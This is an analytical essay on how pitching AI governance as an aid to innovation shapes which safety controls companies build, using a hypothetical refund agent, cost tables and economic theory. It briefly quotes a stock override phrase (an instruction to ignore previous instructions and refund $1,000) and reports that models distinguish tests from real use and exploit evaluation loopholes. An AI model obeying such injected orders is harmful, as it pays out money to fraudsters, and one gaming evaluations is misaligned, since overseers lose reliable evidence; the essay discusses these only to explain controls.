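# How selling governance as an aid to innovation shapes which safety controls get built

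## How safety controls come to be bought and built

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides what an AI system may do and who is accountable for it. Much of it consists of controls, which are measures meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from a system. They range from written policies to spending limits enforced in code. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveys how developers of the most capable models manage risk and lists more than thirty such practices, including audits, incident reports, whistleblower protection and staged releases. It also says that evidence on how well these work in the real world remains limited.

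Software companies sell governance products, consultancies advise on governance, and many governments promote it. Much of the selling rests on the claim that good governance speeds innovation and should not slow deployment. Critics answer that a company that buys governance on those terms will end up with controls that are cheap and easy to show, at the expense of controls that prevent harm. Judging between these views requires knowing how an ordinary company gets its controls.

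### A refund agent and nine controls

A hypothetical company handles returns for several hundred online shops and is about to deploy an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to act over many steps with limited human direction. When a shopper writes that the wrong shoes arrived, the agent looks up the order, checks the story and refunds the money. Agents like this are already on sale. *Amazon Connect Customer aims to fix complex problems now* (Wheatley, 2026) describes one that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, announced on 30 November 2026. It verifies the order, confirms that the wrong item went out, generates a return address and issues the refund. A person takes over only if the sum exceeds the company's pre-approved limit or the case calls for human judgment.

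A fraudster can try to give such an agent orders. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives the example of a message telling the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000. The agent can also misread an honest request and pay twice, or misstate the refund rules, which may cost the shopper money.

The company's engineers might build any of nine controls against these failures, four of which need explaining. An input filter inspects incoming messages and blocks those that look like attacks. An approval prompt stops the agent before a refund until an employee accepts or rejects it. The isolated test environment is a copy of the refund system with invented orders and no real money. In a staged release, the agent serves a handful of shops first and the rest later. The costs and delays below are rough estimates for a company of this size; a bank would pay more for nearly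 every control.

| Control | Cost | Delay it adds | Who outside the company can see it | Harm it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | A few days of staff and legal time | None | Anyone who asks for a copy | Little by itself; settles who should have acted |
| Dashboard | A subscription, or some weeks of engineering | None | Client shops, in a sales demonstration | Losses that build up slowly, if someone is watching |
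| Activity log | Storage and a little engineering | Almost none | Auditors, on request | A second occurrence of the same fault |
| Input filter | A small charge per message | Up to a second or so | Mostly people who try to get past it | Some fraudulent instructions |
| Approval prompt | Staff time, for as long as the agent runs | Minutes to hours per refund | Shoppers who wait; auditors, through records | Bad refunds that the reviewer notices |
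| Refund limit in code | Hours of engineering | None below the limit | Almost nobody | Any single refund above the limit |
| Isolated test environment | Weeks of engineering, then upkeep | Days or weeks before release | Almost nobody | Faults that appear in testing |
| Staged release | Savings that arrive later; extra monitoring | Weeks or months before full use | Shops still waiting for the agent | Harm to most shops from a fault the first few expose |
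| Named person able to halt the agent | On-call pay and a switch that works | None until someone uses it | The name, easily; the working switch, hardly | Further losses after the first warning |

Several of these controls are gates, meaning they can delay or stop a release or an action until a condition is met, such as a manager's approval, passing tests, or a small enough sum. The log and the dashboard are not gates, because the refund goes out whatever they record.

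Gates need not be slow. AWS's developer tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* sets a refund limit with one statement that permits refunds below $1,000. The rule sits at a gateway between the agent and the payment tool, outside the agent's own code, so it holds however the agent behaves. A test request for $500 goes through and one for $2,000 fails. Setup takes two deployments of two to three minutes each, and a shopper who is owed $60 never notices the limit. The rule has an obvious gap because it checks each refund separately, so twenty refunds of $900 would all pass, for a total of $18,000. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), AWS guidance reposted by the Hong Kong college HKU SPACE, closes this gap with a rule that takes the agent's earlier actions into account and caps the total it can pay out in a session.

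A setting can also determine whether a filter delays an agent. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes two ways to run the same filter. It can finish before the agent starts, which OpenAI recommends where a wrong start would be costly or risky, or it can run alongside the agent where speed matters more. The choice is serious for an agent that pays out money, and nobody outside the company that built the agent would know which option the engineers had chosen.

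The table's fourth column covers visibility. A control is visible if an outsider can easily confirm that it exists, whether or not it works. The written policy is the clearest example. The refund limit is much harder to confirm, though engineers can make it easier. When limits sit inside application code, a security team has to read the code to check for the right rules. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, another repost from AWS, recommends moving them into a separate policy that people can read and audit. Even then, reading the policy confirms only that the rule exists. For a policy that is in place but has no effect, AWS's own troubleshooting notes recommend checking that the system is running in its enforcing mode.

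Assurance is evidence, often from a third party, that a control exists and works. The two test requests, for $500 and $2,000, are a small example of assurance. A copy of the rule is only partial assurance, because it shows that the control exists but not that it works.

### From proposal to product

Suppose the engineers begin with the approval prompt. OpenAI advises having a person oversee sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes actions, such as large refunds, until confidence in the agent grows. The engineers go further and propose that an employee approve every refund for the first three months.

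Managers then work out how much staff time the reviews would take. If the company pays 10,000 refunds a day and a review takes two minutes, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or about 42 people on eight-hour shifts. If employees review only refunds of $1,000 or more, and one refund in 200 is that large, the work shrinks to 50 reviews and less than two hours. The managers fund the second version. They have another reason to keep reviews few, since the AWS product that Wheatley described includes tools for spotting agents that force too many handoffs to humans. A manager who follows that measure will probably come to see each approval as a fault in the agent. However, while permissions that are too fine cancel the efficiency the agent was supposed to bring, permissions that are too coarse leave it room to act in ways nobody expected, according to Huxiu's *从管模型到管行为* (2026), a Chinese account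 of an article by Landry Signé for the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank.

Sales staff have to win over the shops. They want to promise instant refunds and have something to show on a screen, so the dashboard becomes a higher priority. Some shops will ask to set their own threshold, and the engineers add a setting for it. The shoppers, who are not part of these discussions, mostly want their money back quickly.

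Bengio and colleagues describe audits as reviews of how a system performs or whether an organisation complies with its own policies and outside standards. An auditor checking compliance would, for example, sample refunds above $1,000 and look for a recorded approval of each one. Engineers can satisfy this by adding a log to the agent, or by building the process so that the agent cannot skip a step. 최 (2026), in *AWS, 기업 AI 에이전트에 업무 절차 연결 지원⋯"실행·이력 확인까지*, reported on an AWS feature that takes the second approach, using a refund as the example. The agent can start the process and supply the order number and the reason. The eligibility check, the manager's approval and the payout then follow in an order the company has fixed in advance, and the system keeps a history that shows which step failed. The same feature therefore enforces the approval step and records it, although the record cannot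 show whether the manager read the case before approving it.

An insurer asked to cover losses from the agent will want to know the worst case. If each refund has a limit, a rough ceiling on losses is that limit multiplied by the number of refunds the agent can issue in an hour and the number of hours before someone halts it. At $999 a refund, sixty refunds an hour and an eight-hour night with nobody on duty, the ceiling is $479,520. The insurer can ask for a lower limit, a cap on the total, or a named person on the night shift. The night-shift person is the weakest of these controls if, according to Huxiu's account, agents act far faster than people can step in.

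Regulators make different demands. Under a California rule that starts on 1 January 2027, businesses must try to connect a customer stuck with a chatbot to a person within 15 minutes, or else call back, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). The rule doesn't directly address wrong refunds, but it does require the company to keep staff available. Those staff might review refunds in quiet hours, or they might be too busy answering calls to review anything.

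Courts also matter, because they decide who pays when a control was missing. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's own web page ruled out claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages (Rivers, 2024). PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes this as the ruling in which companies' legal exposure for chatbot errors took shape.

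The case is a useful check on the table. A refund limit or an approval prompt would not have helped Moffatt, since the chatbot paid nothing out, and an input filter would have let an honest question through. Comparing the chatbot's answers with the airline's policy page before release might well have caught the error. But about sixty such awards would equal one salary of $50,000, so liability on this scale gives a manager little reason to pay for testing unless the same wrong answer reaches many people. The manager also cannot look up what a larger failure would cost. Bengio and colleagues consider it unsettled whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, partly because responsibility is spread over developers, application builders, deployers and users.

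By the time the agent goes live, a review of every refund has turned into a pause on about fifty refunds a day, plus a log, a dashboard, a cap on the total and a written policy to send to shops. This is not obviously worse than what the engineers asked for. Forty-two people with two minutes per case might have approved most refunds with little scrutiny, and the cap limits losses even when nobody is paying attention.

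### The enabling claim

At each of these stages, someone has to justify the control to someone who could refuse it. They can argue that it prevents harm, or they can make the enabling claim, which is that governance speeds innovation. People often illustrate the enabling claim by comparing governance to the brakes that let a driver go fast.

The weak form of the claim is that some governance speeds innovation. Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, made a version of it in a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, writing that a shared understanding of AI would "build trust, enable adoption" and lead to prosperity. The report's executive summary says that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and so hold back adoption. For example, a shop that has hesitated for months over the refund agent might sign once it learns that no refund can exceed $1,000. One real case like this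 would make the weak form true, and it would be surprising if there were none.

The strong form is that governance should never slow deployment. This does not follow from the weak form, because the fact that a refund limit helps to close sales is no reason to think a staged release will. Of the controls in the table, the rule allows the policy, the dashboard, the log, the filter that runs alongside the agent and the person who can halt it. It also allows the refund limit, one of the more effective controls, at least for shoppers with ordinary claims. It excludes the approval prompt, the staged release and, if the release has to wait for the results, the test environment. The strong form therefore excludes controls that cause delay, but this alone does not show that it favours useless ones. To reach that conclusion, the critics need a further premise about what buyers can see.

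A defender of the strong form can soften it by measuring speed over a longer period. A staged release slows this month's launch, but if it prevents a scandal that would have taken the agent offline until spring, the company is further ahead by the end of the year. Almost any control that works could then count as speeding up deployment, which makes the claim hard to test. The claim is stricter and easier to test when "deployment" means the next release.

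### When the claim changes what gets built

If the company drops the approval prompt altogether, that alone is not evidence about the enabling claim. Reviewers cost money, and a competitor may be paying refunds in seconds. Bengio and colleagues give general reasons to expect such a choice. Companies have less incentive to prevent harms that fall on third parties or are hard to trace, and a developer that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. They are writing about the makers of general-purpose models, but a returns company faces the same pressures and would skimp on slow controls even if nobody had ever called governance an aid to innovation.

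The claim shapes what gets built only if it changes the outcome while costs and competition stay the same. Early on, engineers who know that their directors want governance without delay might never propose the staged release. Later, a sales team that has told shops that safety causes no delay might find it awkward to ask them to wait for a test. The change could also be for the better, since a manager who would otherwise have refused all spending on safety may fund the refund limit after hearing that it wins clients.

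The most useful cases are those in which cost and the pitch that governance aids innovation would lead a company to different choices. If a company refuses a gate that costs almost nothing and that its competitors already have, a rule against delay explains the refusal better than cost or competition does. If companies that never use the pitch drop the same controls as companies that do, the pitch probably has little effect on which controls get built. Timing also helps, because a slogan adopted after the engineers lost their test environment cannot have caused the loss. Most of the records that would settle these questions stay inside companies, so outsiders have to rely on documents that do get out, such as price lists, product documentation, certificates and the forms that buyers send to suppliers.

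## The case that governance speeds deployment

Supporters of the enabling claim start with the delays a company already has. Before the returns company can release its refund agent, an engineer asks the legal department whether the agent may read old customer emails, and waits a week for the reply. A client shop sends forty security questions. A manager who has never approved such a system puts off the decision until someone else has looked at it. The company may be waiting partly because it has no governance programme, so nobody settled these questions beforehand. On this view, good governance replaces work people already do slowly, so it can save time overall even though each control takes some.

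### Five ways to save time

Governance saves time most obviously by settling questions that colleagues would otherwise argue over case by case. Joseph Wallace, in *AI governance*, describes engineers who no longer stop to ask lawyers whether they may use a dataset, because someone has already classified and cleared it and they can find the answer in 30 seconds. Wallace runs data and AI governance at the software company Adobe and offers this as an illustration, without measurements. Vrushali Sawant, a data scientist at SAS, another software company, likewise expects clear rules to cut down on endless "should we ship this?" debates. Russell Vought, director of the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), applied the idea to federal agencies in the memo *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. Vought wants agencies to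 streamline approvals for closely related uses of AI that carry similar risks.

If this is right, the time saved should grow with the number of similar systems. Suppose the returns company spends three weeks agreeing that an agent may refund up to $1,000 without approval. The rule doesn't speed up the refund agent's launch, which had to wait for it, but reusing the rule for a later agent that handles exchanges could save the whole three weeks. Questions to the legal department should also become rarer. But a new rule saves time only if it settles a question. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found that AI guidance layered on existing procurement rules can be hard for US agencies and their suppliers to navigate, particularly when they try to work out when in a purchase to assess the risks.

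A supplier can also sell faster if it has the evidence ready before the buyer asks. Sanders (2026), writing in *AI Governance* for the governance software company Credo AI, cites the research firm Gartner's figure that 67% of enterprise buyers now require proof of AI governance. Sanders says that ready documents and certificates help close deals 30–40% faster and raise the win rate on competitive bids by an estimated 25%. These figures come from a vendor describing the benefits of its own kind of product, and Sanders doesn't explain how they were calculated. The claim about speed could be tested by measuring how long buyers' checks take, since ready documents can take 40 days off a 100-day sale only if those checks were taking at least 40 days.

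Buyers, investors and insurers all ask about AI assurance. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the British technology trade body techUK reports that investors want evidence of it before they put money in and that insurers take it into account when they decide on cover. Having this evidence ready should therefore shorten the time between a first meeting and a signed contract, mostly in sales to large or regulated customers. It should not change how long engineers take to build and test the product. Any lead over competitors should shrink as they assemble the same evidence.

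Automated checks save time by replacing meetings. Sanders contrasts companies that automate their controls with competitors "stifled by legal reviews and manual fire drills". The refund limit is a small example, since the gateway rejects a $2,000 request without a discussion. Companies that release software more often gain more. If every release waits two days for a review meeting, a company that releases weekly spends 104 days a year waiting, while one that releases annually spends two. A check that takes ten minutes would recover nearly all of that time. However, automated checks work only for questions that engineers can state exactly. Software can tell whether a refund exceeds $1,000, but people may still need to meet about whether the agent treats bereaved customers decently. False alarms also reduce the gain, and the security news site Dark Reading warns that people may start to ignore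 automated tests that raise too many.

Early checks take time at first but save time later by avoiding rework. In Wallace's example, governance staff join the design discussions, so a product launch avoids a last-minute privacy review and a six-week delay. Sawant describes two companies with AI customer service systems. Company A rushes to market, while Company B takes three extra weeks to add fairness checks, monitoring and clear lines of accountability. Six months later, Company A is rebuilding from scratch after its system discriminated against some customers, and Company B has expanded into three new markets. Sawant adds, "This isn't a hypothetical," but the survey figures that follow cover how far organisations trust their AI and whether it deserves that trust, not how often three weeks of checks prevent a rebuild.

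If a rebuild takes 26 weeks and three weeks of checks always prevent it, the checks save time on average only when the chance of a rebuild without them exceeds about 12%. If they catch half the faults, that chance must exceed 23%. Under this mechanism, first releases should come later but be followed by fewer rebuilds and withdrawals, while products with little to go wrong should only be delayed.

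Finally, boards and regulators may permit more once they trust the process. Vought told agencies to let their heads delegate the acceptance of risk to suitable officials, so that "swift action is possible with sufficient guardrails in place". Sanders promises suppliers entry to finance, healthcare and government. At the returns company, directors might allow automatic refunds up to $1,000 for three months, review the losses and then raise the limit to $5,000. Trust in the process explains such decisions only if directors allow more after a good record and less after a bad one.

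Companies should gain very different amounts, because settled rules and automated checks save time only where they replace disputes and meetings. A large, cautious company has many of these to replace, but a five-person start-up that ships without asking anyone has almost none. Early checks would slow the start-up down, and it would recover the time only if they prevented a failure.

### From cartels to sports cars

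Supporters usually summarize the argument by comparing governance to a car's brakes. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the comparison in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) to defend business practices that restrict competition. He argued that investing while technology changes is so uncertain that firms need some protection before they will try. Economists accept patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts as normal protection. A firm that can't get these may keep prices high to recover its costs sooner, or build spare capacity to fight off rivals. Schumpeter argued that such restrictions often protect a long expansion, even though an official who examines the firm at one moment sees only the restriction. He found this no more paradoxical than cars travelling "faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes".

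The restrictive practices Schumpeter compared to brakes protect only the firm making the investment, and customers may pay for them through higher prices. Two pages later, he acknowledged that many restrictive practices do harm output in the long run, that an economy-wide cartel system might "sabotage all progress", and that the net effect depends on the circumstances of each case. His position is close to the weak form of the enabling claim, that some brakes help.

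Security professionals were applying the comparison to their own work by 2006, apparently without drawing on Schumpeter. In *Being a good brake* (2006), a blogger at Security Catalyst assumes that readers have probably heard it. The blogger grants that "brakes are an inhibitor" but points out that most people would drive very slowly without them. The post was a response to colleagues who had come to see security staff as a barrier and an overhead, and were going around them. Larry Pesce, a security tester, praised the comparison but added that security staff can't act as brakes unless the company backs them.

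There were good commercial reasons to like the comparison. Bruce Schneier observed in *How to Sell Security* (2008) that people buy something they want more readily than a defence against something they want to avoid. A manager who sees no point in paying for crash protection may well pay for speed. Jobs were at stake too. In *The Anatomy of Security Disasters*, Marcus Ranum quotes Alan Paller, founder of the security training organisation SANS, as saying that security people's careers depend on "their ability to enable the business securely". These incentives give people a reason to repeat the comparison without checking it, though they don't make it false.

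Some versions of the brake analogy leave out stopping. Dark Reading repeats a security saying that cars have brakes so that they can go fast, not so that they can stop. The same article criticises "security gates" for software projects. *Faster than the bear & dodging the moose* relays a story about a board member who asked why race cars have brakes, and gives the same answer, since a Formula 1 driver without them would have to crawl. The blogger dismisses "enablement" as a weasel word but keeps the claim about speed, and also wants brakes for avoiding a moose in the road.

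Advocates of AI governance have compared it to both brakes and fuel. In Masters of Scale's *How to make AI more responsible*, a podcast episode from the Biden presidency, Navrina Singh, founder and chief executive of Credo AI, compared AI to a Bugatti or a Ferrari and governance to its brakes and pit crew. Suraj Srinivasan (2026), a professor at Harvard Business School, said that the fastest cars need the best brakes, and that the brakes are there to stop the car from crashing. He added that companies are adopting AI faster than anyone can work out which brakes it needs. A few weeks later, Sanders, at Credo AI, said that governance "isn't a brake; it's fuel".

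### Miessler's objection

The security writer Daniel Miessler once compared security to the brakes that let a car go faster, but later gave up the comparison. Miessler objects that it measures a car with brakes against a car without any, when a car's normal speed already assumes brakes and better brakes are an improvement like any other. Miessler instead likens security to plumbing, since a chief executive sees both a web application firewall and a sprinkler system as operating expenses.

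Miessler also distrusts the word "enabler". A friend had argued that an oven mitt enables cooking because the cook would get burned without it. By that standard, fire extinguishers and the car park also enable business, so a buyer learns nothing from hearing security called an enabler.

One reply is to compare better brakes with worse ones. Thinkers360's *Why are those brakes so big* argues that big brakes allow faster lap times. For example, a driver travelling at 70 metres per second might have to slow to 30 for a bend. Brakes that slow the car by 10 metres per second every second need 200 metres, and brakes twice as strong need 100. The driver with the stronger brakes can hold full speed for another 100 metres, which saves a little over half a second at each bend but nothing on a straight road. Governance should likewise speed deployment where managers are holding back for fear of a loss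 they couldn't stop in time, but not at a company that was never going to slow down. A driver can also misuse good brakes, as Thinkers360 concedes, and riding them all the way round makes the lap slower.

According to Dark Reading, a number of studies found that people with anti-lock brakes tend to drive faster, follow more closely and brake later, so the brakes brought no measurable improvement in road safety. On this account, anti-lock brakes do support the claim that better brakes enable more speed, but riskier driving cancelled out the whole safety gain. The returns company could likewise speed up deployment without reducing harm if it capped total refunds and then let the agent handle riskier claims until losses returned to their old level.

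The best reply to Miessler is that a new technology may not have brakes yet. Lipton (2010), in *Trains, Elevators, and Computer Science*, tells how Elisha Otis made lifts safe in 1853. The taut rope held the lift's brake in, and if the rope went slack, the brake sprang out and stopped the fall. The public was not convinced until the next year, when Otis rode up an open shaft at a fair several times a day and cut the rope in front of the crowd. By Lipton's account, this made tall buildings possible, because people would otherwise have been afraid to use the lifts. Builders were choosing between a lift with a brake and a lift without one, which is the comparison Miessler rejects for cars. If Srinivasan is right about AI, some companies face a similar choice now.

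Otis's brake is an especially convenient case for the enabling claim because it delays passengers only if the rope fails. The refund limit is similar, but a staged release takes time even when nothing goes wrong. George Westinghouse's train brake, which Lipton also describes, is a harder case. A loss of air pressure puts the brakes on, so a leak stops the train. Lipton once sat for about an hour on a train from Washington to Princeton because an air hose had broken. The brake makes it reasonable to run long, fast trains, but it delayed this one while working as intended. People who want controls that can stop an AI release can therefore accept the comparison with brakes and still reject the strong form of the enabling claim.

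Miessler's complaint about the word "enabler" still holds after these replies. Anyone who calls a control an enabler should be able to name a deployment that somebody was holding back because that control was missing. Otis could have pointed to buildings, but vendors more often point to general measures such as trust.

### From "some governance" to "governance"

Several supporters begin with the weak form and end with the strong one. Sawant's Company B spends three weeks on checks before it launches, yet Sawant concludes that governance is "not a constraint on innovation". The checks were a constraint, and the example supports governance only if they were worth the delay. Wallace starts with the weak form, saying that good governance lets "smart people" move fast without breaking things that matter, but also says that governance "is not a control function". If so, nobody in governance has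 the job of refusing anything. Wallace's early privacy review would then be of little use, because a reviewer who attends design meetings saves time later only if the engineers have to change a bad design.

The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, published Wallace's article. It labels the article as opinion and describes itself as policy neutral, so the article is evidence of one experienced practitioner's view, which the association has not adopted. Singh's account of selling to companies helps explain why practitioners and vendors overstate the claim that governance speeds deployment. Singh told the podcast that everyone raises a hand for innovation, but the hands go down when people are asked who wants to do it responsibly.

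The British government makes a more careful version of the claim in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), where the minister Feryal Clark argues that assurance builds confidence, which encourages firms to invest in AI and so drives growth. Clark also promises growth from the assurance industry itself, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024 and could reach £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. One kind of growth can happen without the other, since an audit adds to the industry's income whether or not it finds a fault.

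In the roadmap, officials acknowledge this weakness. They say the quality of the assurance now on sale is unclear, and cite a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could result in harm. They also acknowledge that assurance can be slow. Certification under the Common Criteria, an existing scheme for evaluating security products, takes six months to a year on average, and many firms have opted out because of the cost. The officials consider the market too immature for certifying AI assurance processes and prefer to start by building a profession with its own code of ethics. None of this amounts to the strong form of the case that governance speeds deployment.

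American officials have used stronger language. Vought instructed agencies to "redefine AI governance as an enabler of effective and safe innovation". In the White House's announcement of the policy (2025), Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, blamed slow adoption largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Taken literally, Vought's instruction comes close to the strong form, because an office that held up a project would no longer count as doing governance.

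Yet the memo's detailed rules restrict the use of "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system and complete an impact assessment before deploying it. If they can't adequately reduce its risks, they must stop using it.

The exceptions reflect the concern for speed. An agency can run a small, time-limited pilot without the full set of controls if its chief AI officer certifies the pilot. The officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", but must justify each waiver in writing, report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it is still valid. The agency must also publish a summary to the extent the law allows.

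Even these exceptions don't show that the new language changed much. FAS says the Biden administration's earlier memo already had safeguards for high-impact systems and clear waiver processes. It finds similar elements in Vought's memo, which is more flexible and leaves more to each agency. Brookings titled its piece *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy*. An administration that wanted governance to be an enabler thus kept controls much like those it inherited, at least on paper.

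## The case that selling governance this way favours visible, cheap controls

Critics of the enabling claim expect companies to build controls that look more effective than they are. Their selection argument has four premises: buyers cannot observe how safe an AI system is; they pay instead for what they can see; much of the harm from a failure falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller; and a company that has promised governance without delay rules out slow controls before weighing their benefits. If all this is true, companies will spend on policies and dashboards rather than staged releases and test environments, even where the latter would prevent far more harm.

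Economists and sociologists worked out most of the theory decades ago, while studying used cars, cash machines, schools and employment law. It supports the premises about buyers and outsiders well. The premise about delay has much less support, and it is the only one that concerns how companies sell governance.

### Hidden safety

Good products can vanish from a market in which only the sellers know the quality, as George Akerlof showed in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). To put Akerlof's example in dollars, suppose owners value their used cars at anything from nothing to $2,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does, so every car should be sold. But buyers can't tell the cars apart, so all cars sell at one price. At $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $500 on average to their owners and $750 to buyers,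 so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, the owners of the better cars won't sell, and the remaining cars are worth about $560 on average to buyers. At every price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so no cars are sold.

The returns company might face a milder version of this. Suppose it spends six weeks running its refund agent in a test environment, a rival spends an afternoon, and both tell shops that their agents are safe. A shop that can't tell the agents apart will pay the same for either, but the company that tested longer has higher costs. Akerlof adds that the reward for quality in such a market goes mostly to sellers as a group. If the six weeks of testing prevents a scandal, shops will think better of all refund agents, including the rival's.

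AI differs from used cars in that the seller may not know the quality either. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder, since models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Ignorance that both sides share doesn't drive out good products, because Akerlof found that trade goes ahead normally if buyers and sellers make the same estimates of each car's quality. But the returns company knows how long it tested, and the shops don't. The selection argument is therefore easier to defend if it rests on hidden effort rather than hidden safety. A company has little commercial reason to pay for effort that no customer can confirm.

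Akerlof also described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. If the returns company promised to reimburse shops for any wrong refund, the shops would no longer need to know how it had tested the agent. A brand name lets disappointed customers retaliate by buying less in future. Both work best for failures that customers notice and can trace. A shop will find duplicate refunds in its monthly accounts, but it may never learn that the agent turned away shoppers who had good claims and then gave up.

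### Why visible controls sell

Akerlof's theory explains why careful sellers may spend less on quality, but not why they would spend the money on a dashboard instead. Michael Spence showed that a visible sign can inform buyers about quality if it is more expensive for careless sellers to produce than for careful ones. Few of the refund agent's visible controls meet this condition. A written policy, for example, takes a few days of staff time whether or not anyone follows it. A shop that understood this would pay nothing extra for the policy, so critics also need to explain why buyers pay for signs that reveal so little about quality.

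The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) that organisations adopt many rules and departments because other people expect them, whether or not they improve the work. A company needs No Smoking signs to avoid charges of negligence, even if nobody enforces the ban. An econometric analysis can reassure investors about a plan although "no one may read, understand, or believe" it. If the plan fails, managers can point to the analysis to show that they were prudent.

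A buyer may want the same protection. If the agent goes wrong, a manager who chose a supplier with a policy and a dashboard has something to show the shop's directors. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson observed that managers often buy products they know to be suboptimal or even defective from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to lose their jobs when things go wrong. A visible control protects these managers from blame, so better information about safety would not change their choice unless their directors could see it too.

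Meyer and Rowan also explain how a control can survive without working. Formal rules often clash with daily work, so organisations let practice depart from the rules, which Meyer and Rowan call decoupling. Managers tend to avoid close inspection because it would expose the gap. So do outsiders such as accreditation bodies and trustees, who accept credentials at face value. At the returns company, the procedure might require a manager to approve every refund of $1,000 or more, while the manager clicks through fifty cases in five minutes. The directors, the auditor and the shops might prefer not to ask how long each case took.

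None of this has to be dishonest. Meyer and Rowan think that people who publicly commit themselves to a procedure often work hard behind the scenes to make things go right, and they take no position on whether decoupled organisations are less effective overall. They also expect appearances to matter less where customers can easily evaluate the product. A shop can count wrong refunds, so a supplier whose agent issues many of them will struggle to reassure the shop with a policy. The shop will find it much harder to check that the agent is fair or well governed.

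Vague laws can encourage the same behaviour. The Civil Rights Act banned discrimination without clearly defining it, so American employers had to work out what the term meant and how to measure compliance, according to Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law*, which summarises a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman. Many employers set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which outsiders could easily see. The danger is symbolic compliance, in which an organisation adopts the outward form of a requirement without the practice behind it. The offices could still be useful, since their staff could press for real changes. But an AI rule that asked for "appropriate" oversight would be similarly vague, and companies that sell governance products would have an interest in treating the features they already offer as enough to meet it.

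Audits should bring practice closer to the formal controls, but auditors need evidence to check. Michael Power, in *The Audit Society* (1997), described an explosion of auditing in Britain and North America from the early 1980s, as the practice spread from company accounts to medicine, the environment and teaching. Auditors rarely have time to repeat the work they are checking, so they look at the systems meant to control it and the records those systems leave. This gives organisations a reason to prefer controls that leave good records. The approval prompt produces an entry for every large refund, while an engineer's decision to hold back an agent that seemed unreliable may produce only one email.

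Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, returned to three criticisms of the book: that it concentrated on Britain, that it tended to choose cases where audit had already had the effects in question, and that it lacked a theory of what keeps those effects going. The objection about choosing cases applies to the selection argument too. Examples of useless dashboards don't show how often companies pass over a cheap, visible control for a slow one that works.

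### Harm to outsiders

Even perfectly informed buyers may choose too little safety if somebody else pays for the failures. Anderson's best evidence is a comparison of banks. When an American customer disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless, and epidemics of fraud followed. American banks spent less on security but spent it more effectively, so they suffered much less fraud.

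In Anderson's comparison, liability seems to have affected which controls the banks chose, as well as how hard they tried. If critics are right about AI, companies could likewise spend a great deal on governance and get little safety from it. However, the comparison covers only a few countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways.

Anderson also repeats the economist Hal Varian's point that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using those machines against Amazon or Microsoft. Similarly, a shop that buys a refund agent will pay to prevent duplicate refunds, because they come out of its own account. It has less reason to pay for a control that prevents wrongful refusals, because they save it money.

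Product evaluations can suffer from the same problem. Under the Common Criteria, the certification scheme that British officials described as slow and expensive, the company that makes a product also pays for its evaluation and can shop around for the evaluator who asks the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about six disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. Bad evaluations would turn up in disputes, so these cases are weak evidence about a typical certificate. But wherever sellers choose and pay their own evaluators, they have an incentive to pick lenient ones.

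### Two controls compared

A hypothetical example shows how hidden safety and outside harm combine. The returns company is considering a dashboard and a staged release, with the following costs and benefits in thousands of dollars.

| | Dashboard | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the control | 50 | 200 |
| Cost of delay | 0 | 300 |
| Sales won from rivals | 150 | 0 |
| Harm avoided, to the company | 20 | 200 |
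| Harm avoided, to others | 0 | 700 |
| **Result for the company** | **+120** | **−300** |
| **Result for society** | **−30** | **+400** |

The company gains 120 from the dashboard (150 + 20 − 50) and loses 300 on the staged release (200 − 200 − 300). The result for society excludes the 150 in sales, because rivals lose what the company gains, and includes all the harm, whoever suffers it. A company that follows its own interest will therefore build the dashboard, which costs society 30, and reject the staged release, which would be worth 400 to society.

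These figures treat the sales as pure profit and the whole cost of delay as a loss to society, such as shops waiting longer for a useful agent. If some of the 300 is business that goes to a rival in the meantime, society loses less and the staged release looks even better. The dashboard could also be worthwhile if it avoided 60 of harm, because society would then gain 10. Defenders of compliance certificates reply that cheap controls do often reduce harm.

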